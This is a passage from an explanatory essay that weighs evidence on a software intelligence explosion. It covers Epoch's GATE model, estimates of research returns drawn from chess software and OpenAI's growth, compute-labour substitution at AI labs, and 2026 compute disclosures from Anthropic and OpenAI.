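The model then combines the tasks done by AI and human workers using a CES formula with ρ = −0.65. The tasks that AI can't do therefore limit the gains from automating the others, but people moving into those tasks reduces this effect. If AI did 30 percent of tasks in unlimited quantity and every displaced worker switched to the other 70 percent, the economy's effective labour would rise to about 2.5 times its original level. If AI did 50 percent, it would rise to 5.8 times. Output grows, and the planner reinvests part of it in AI.

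GATE uses the Jones equation for software, but the input is dollars of research spending, not the number of human or AI researchers. AI labour therefore feeds back into AI research only through this spending, and better software doesn't directly enlarge the research force the way it does in the equation E = cA. Potlogea and Ho, two of GATE's developers, accept in *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) that a software intelligence explosion as people usually imagine it can't happen in the model. Software efficiency could rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew by more than about 1,000 percent. Because GATE's structure rules out such an explosion, the model isn't evidence against one.

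The model predicts explosive economic growth. With default settings, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. The model's planner would also have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, compared with $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project. Epoch built three optional restrictions to make the model less aggressive: developers don't capture all the benefits of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers can't change tasks. With all three switched on, growth still reaches 12 percent once AI can do 40 percent of tasks.

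The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, called it "a rich analytical framework". Sceptics object that it ignores the slow spread of new technology, the robots that manual work would need, and the power of large firms to restrict output. Some AI researchers think it is too conservative because it leaves out both a software intelligence explosion and AI's contribution to productivity in general. Potlogea and Ho take criticism from both sides as a reason for moderate confidence. But errors in opposite directions need not cancel out, and Potlogea and Ho can't fully explain why investment in the model is so much higher than actual investment.

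In *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, Epoch AI advises readers to treat the results as a qualitative picture. Results for the period around and after full automation call for particular caution, because models like GATE, in which growth comes from adding workers and machines, often predict that growth levels off then. The paper proposes checking this with a version in which AI also produces new ideas outside computing. The model's developers left such ideas out partly because they would often produce hyperbolic growth, which the planner's calculation can't easily handle.

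### What Erdil and Besiroglu expect

Besiroglu told Patel in 2025 that talk of an intelligence explosion was like calling the industrial revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. He and Erdil expected AI that could do everything a remote worker does to arrive around 2045, give or take about five years. But Besiroglu called the chance of a software intelligence explosion "quite high" if AI reached human level in 2027. Compute wouldn't have grown much by then, so software would have to account for much of the progress.

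Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, takes the possibility of an intelligence explosion seriously. According to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil sees around a 20 percent chance that such an explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. In the conversation, Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance, over the next three years, of a feedback loop on fixed compute that lasts for many orders of magnitude. His median date for full automation is 2040. Kokotajlo, the other guest, thinks an explosion by 2029 is more likely than not.

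Erdil's range overlaps with Davidson's 10 to 40 percent, though Davidson sets no date and defines the event differently. Davidson wasn't sure that he disagreed with Epoch's overall conclusion. Neither side has measured how well researchers can replace compute when one grows enormously and the other stays fixed. Besiroglu said in 2025 that "the data that bears on this is just really quite poor". He knew of labs that give several training teams different amounts of compute and staff, and he wanted them to publish the results. He thought even those results wouldn't settle much, because companies rarely let the two inputs get far out of balance.

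## Estimates from past software progress and scaling experiments

Companies rarely let researchers and compute get far out of balance, so economists have to estimate the returns to research effort (r) from ordinary growth, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. If r is above 1, fully automated research on a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating, as long as experiments don't run short of compute.

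### Chess and other software

In 2024, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho published estimates for five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. As Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains, Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update adds to the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho calculated how much extra computing time would have raised the rating by the same amount, and treated this as the gain in efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They got an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error away.

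They trusted this estimate most because it tracks both efficiency and effort closely over time. The other four fields were computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) and SAT solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once). For each, they had only one average growth rate for efficiency, and they used the number of publishing authors as a proxy for effort. With a single growth rate, they couldn't tell whether progress slowed when effort did, or whether the Jones equation fits the field. The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four fields, but the difference from 1 was not statistically significant in any of them.

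The chess estimate is also an imperfect guide to AI, because developers test changes to Stockfish by having computers play games with it. The estimate therefore measures the return to experiments at least as much as the return to thinking. Adding researchers without adding chips would increase the amount of thinking but not the computing power available for experiments.

All five estimates are still far above those for the US economy as a whole. For the economy, a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put r at about 0.32, and Epoch's replication gave a median of 0.25.

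### A calculation from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill returned to the question in 2025. When they used the number of papers as a proxy for effort, their central estimates were again above 1 for computer vision and reinforcement learning, and higher still for language models. But paper counts leave out much of the work of training models, so they also tried a calculation based on OpenAI between 2022 and 2025.

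They used continuous growth rates of 1.3 a year for spending on compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software efficiency. These correspond to yearly increases of about 3.7, 2.3 and 3 times. To combine compute and staff into one measure of effort, they gave compute a weight of 0.67, on the theory that in a competitive market an input's share of spending reflects its contribution. OpenAI's 2024 budget of $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries implies a weight of 0.59. A broader count, which includes staff equity, implies about 0.75. They took the average. Their formula then gives

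$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

This is the return when compute and labour grow together, but in a software intelligence explosion only labour grows. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, labour's weight of 0.33 reduces r to about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that the same reduction would bring all their other estimates below 1.

The result depends heavily on the rate of software progress, and 3 times a year may be too low. That figure matches a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on language models from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from December 2025, puts the rate at about 6 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimates 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025. It draws a line through the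 models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. A reader's comment on the LessWrong version attributes this result mainly to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

Ho and Whitfill's essay covers only the case of 3 times a year. The table's other rows apply their formula to Ho's 2026 best guess of 10 times a year and to both ends of Ho's 80 percent interval, with the other inputs unchanged.

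| Yearly gain in software efficiency | r when compute and staff both grow | r when compute is fixed (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 times | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50 times | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With compute fixed, software efficiency would have to grow a little over 30-fold a year for r to reach 1. That rate is within Ho's interval but about three times the best guess. The value of r also depends on the weight on compute. At 10-fold annual growth, a weight of 0.59 raises r with compute fixed from 0.67 to 0.85.

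One of Ho and Whitfill's doubts about the data is that the calculation ignores research done outside OpenAI, which OpenAI benefits from. For example, language models use "residual connections", an idea that owes much to computer vision. Research outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly than research inside them, so counting it would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But outside ideas may be less useful if nobody has tried them on large models.

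The formula also assumes that software has improved at a constant rate, which is doubtful. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, midway through the period Ho and Whitfill studied. If software progress also sped up then, combining a recent rate of progress with the average growth of effort since 2022 could overstate r.

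### Forethought's higher estimate

Forethought adjusts Epoch's 2024 computer vision estimate of about 1.4 to reflect conditions during an intelligence explosion. Its median is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and it estimates a chance of about 60 percent that progress would accelerate after AI took over research.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
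| More efficient training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning and other methods applied after the main training add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware on which new kinds of method start to work | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

Forethought bases the first adjustment on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that doubling, the same calculation would give about 0.6.

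Forethought's largest disagreement with Ho and Whitfill is about how much r falls when experiment compute stops growing. Forethought reduces r by only a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill reduce it by two thirds. Forethought relies on Davidson's point that companies haven't been able to run more large experiments, because training runs have grown too. Growing compute would then have contributed less to past progress than it seems. If Forethought used Ho and Whitfill's reduction and kept its other steps, its estimate of r would fall below the threshold, to about 0.5.

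### Labour and compute at four AI companies

The Cobb-Douglas formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at AI companies so that the debate would no longer have to rely on manufacturing figures.

The dataset has 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering headcount, wages, the rental price of chips and training compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to staff, a company tends to use more compute per employee, and the size of that shift is used to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor.

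In their first model, the two inputs to research are staff and compute, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of compute leads a company to use about six times as much of it per employee. Labour could then easily replace compute, so a shortage of chips wouldn't by itself prevent an explosion.

Their second model replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

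The models disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while large experiments became more expensive. As compute got cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which is what they would do if it could replace staff. But AI models grew so quickly that each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, which suggests that staff couldn't replace them.

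The second model has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, only a press report that OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute was 1 to 3 in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant in their data, even though it is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

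The first model also has problems. If it were right, controlling for the size of training runs shouldn't change the elasticity, but doing so lowers it from 2.58 to about zero. The estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but in one check the elasticity falls to 0.89 (standard error 0.10), which is close to the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 and, taken literally, just low enough for compute to set a ceiling.

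### Methods that work better at scale

Whether researchers need large experiments depends partly on how well small ones reveal a method's value. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes a study in which a team at the University of Chicago's XLab trained a small version of GPT-2, with about 165 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The team measured how much compute each method saved in reaching the same accuracy at predicting text.

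LayerNorm, RoPE and FlashAttention, three methods that work at any scale, together produced a 3.5-fold gain. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, produced no gain in training at the model size tested. Josephson contrasts these results with published estimates of a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer at large scale, and suggests that methods that need scale account for perhaps 99 percent of all past gains. But the team tested only one model size, so the evidence that the biggest gains depend on scale comes mostly from earlier literature.

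*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested scale more directly by training transformers of various sizes alongside LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. According to Ho's 2026 post for Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16, so its advantage grew about fourfold while compute grew thirtyfold. The current version of the paper reports similar advantages of 7.9 and 29 times, measured at two levels of accuracy.

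Ho extended the trend to 10^23 operations and got a total gain of more than 20,000 times. The LSTM experiments had used less than 10^17 operations, and Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. The current version of the paper stops at 1.3 × 10^22 operations, about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments, and estimates a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the move from LSTMs to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88 percent of that gain. The other methods that Gundlach and colleagues tested added less than tenfold in total.

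The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. The efficiency of these models rises by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but it stays at twice the baseline when measured against ordinary transformers, which is a growth rate of zero. A fast historical rate therefore doesn't guarantee that researchers are still finding better methods.

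### What scale does to the estimates of r

Suppose researchers invent a method, and their company then makes its training runs a thousand times larger. If the method works better at scale, its measured gain will grow, and the usual calculation of r will attribute the whole gain to the researchers' work. With a fixed supply of chips, they would get only the original, smaller gain.

In the 2026 post, Ho weighs scale dependence against the faster estimate of software progress. The faster estimate raises r several-fold, but scale dependence means that the standard models overstate what research effort achieves by itself. Ho concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than it seemed before this review of the evidence, but that the bottlenecks aren't strong enough to rule one out. Ho puts the chance of software efficiency rising 100,000-fold in a year at about 15 percent; Davidson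 gave a jump of the same size 10 to 40 percent.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that r needs to come down to correct for scale, but thinks the correction should be small. AI companies probably compare each new model with their methods from only a few months or a year earlier, Davidson argues, and training compute doesn't grow enough in that time to inflate the result by much. In an invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, which suggests a gain of about 3.3 times. When tested at the 2025 scale, the new methods match what the old ones would achieve with 2.5 × 10^25, so the gain is 2.5 times.

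In terms of growth rates, this would lower r by about a quarter. That is less than the reduction of over 40 percent that Forethought made in 2025 for a related reason, but it is enough to matter because the estimates are close to 1. Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress and asks them to publish the data.

Ho also doubts that scale explains everything, because capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data may explain more of the progress. If efficiency improved 10 times a year, it rose about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, but their designs don't look different enough to account for that. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. If AI researchers can keep improving data, they may be able to make rapid progress without larger training runs.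 However, some of the apparent saving comes from leaving compute out of the count. When a small model learns from a large one, estimates of its training compute usually exclude the compute used to train the large one.

### New figures from Anthropic and OpenAI

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published information that partly tests these explanations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. That threshold is only about twice the number of operations used in the largest known training run at the start of 2025. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified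 that the figure includes training after the main run.

This supports Ho's view that recent progress didn't depend mainly on much larger training runs, and it makes scale dependence a less convincing explanation for 2026 than for the years before 2023. But Kaplan gave an upper limit, which doesn't show how quickly Anthropic's own training runs have grown. "Most" also allows exceptions, and a reply to backslashN suggests that the largest models may have used more. If smaller Claude models learned from larger ones, their own training compute would understate the total compute needed to produce them.

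Kaplan's figures are also weak evidence about experiments. A company can keep its final training runs small while spending far more compute on experiments to decide what goes into them, and Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the case that training compute is a bottleneck, but it doesn't settle whether experiment compute would limit a million AI researchers.

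Another problem for the estimates of r is that Ho and Whitfill's calculation assumed steady progress at OpenAI, but the company's pretraining loss has recently fallen much faster than before. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training, and OpenAI published it for 13 models in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that it has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs, better software or both could have caused the change, and telling them apart would require knowing how much compute each model used.
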